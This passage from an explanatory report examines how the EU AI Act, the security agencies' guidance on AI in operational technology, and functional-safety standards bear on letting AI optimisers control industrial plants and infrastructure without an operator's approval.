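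Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A plant in supervised closed-loop mode could therefore comply, but a system that nobody could interrupt would be hard to reconcile with the article. The text sets no limit on how many units one person may supervise or how quickly that person must be able to act. Companies and regulators must judge whether one operator can "effectively" oversee 20 reactors.

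Many industrial optimisers will fall outside Article 14. For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries, steelworks and mines aren't on that list, although AI that is a safety component of a regulated product can qualify as high-risk by another route. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the authorities must also have designated the user as a critical entity. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one power company but not at another.

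The definition of "safety component" is the hardest part to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The second half could cover an optimiser that can overload a power line. But under the regulation's introductory text, systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation do not have a safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. The provider's description of a product may therefore influence its classification more than what the product can do to a plant.

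Removing the operator could change whether a system is classified as high-risk. In draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, software that warns a grid control centre of possible outages is not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself. Traffic software is high-risk if it adjusts the traffic lights, but not if it only analyses traffic. If a company lets the outage-warning software switch loads without approval, one of the reasons for not classifying it as high-risk no longer applies.

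Running a system in advisory mode doesn't reliably exempt it either. The same page classes anomaly-detection software as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission classifies systems by their intended purpose, so human involvement doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

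None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery to separate rules, which should contain equivalent requirements by that same 2028 date. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had come out by then.

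Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation doesn't specify whether switching from advisory to closed-loop mode counts as a significant change. A company that installs an optimiser in 2027 and removes the operators in 2029 could therefore be unsure whether its system is still exempt.

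### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies from six countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. The guidance is more direct than the AI Act about removing operators. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

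Other recommendations support a staged transfer. Companies should set performance thresholds below which control returns to a system without AI, and make sure they can bypass or replace the AI when it fails. They should keep staff able to run equipment by hand and teach them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no error rate at which a company may remove an operator. "Limit" could mean anything from a few setpoints to a whole unit. The guidance is also vague about the human's role. In one place it suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person intervenes, which would let routine actions proceed without approval.

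### What the safety standards cover

Functional-safety standards cover the systems that protect people when equipment fails. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. A closed-loop optimiser with a separate safety instrumented system is an example of the second.

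Binding requirements are still being developed. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would turn these topics into requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The comment period for the specification's part on worked examples closed only in April 2026.

The new edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, depends on that specification, TS 22440. The draft released by BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into classes. It covers class I software, which engineers can assess by existing methods, but class II software, which needs additional methods, is covered only in combination with TS 22440. The new edition was still a draft in spring 2026.

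These documents address whether a safety function is reliable enough. They don't determine whether an ordinary optimiser may choose setpoints without approval. A company could therefore comply with them fully and still let a model waste steam or foul equipment for months.

They matter more if the plant's risk analysis has counted the operator as a safeguard. In the cooling-water example, the operator's response to an alarm made a serious fire ten times less likely. If the company removes the approval but keeps someone who can answer that alarm in time, the analysis may still be able to count that response as a safeguard. If it removes that person too, engineers have to redo the calculation and either find another safeguard that gives the same tenfold reduction or show that the plant is safe enough without it.
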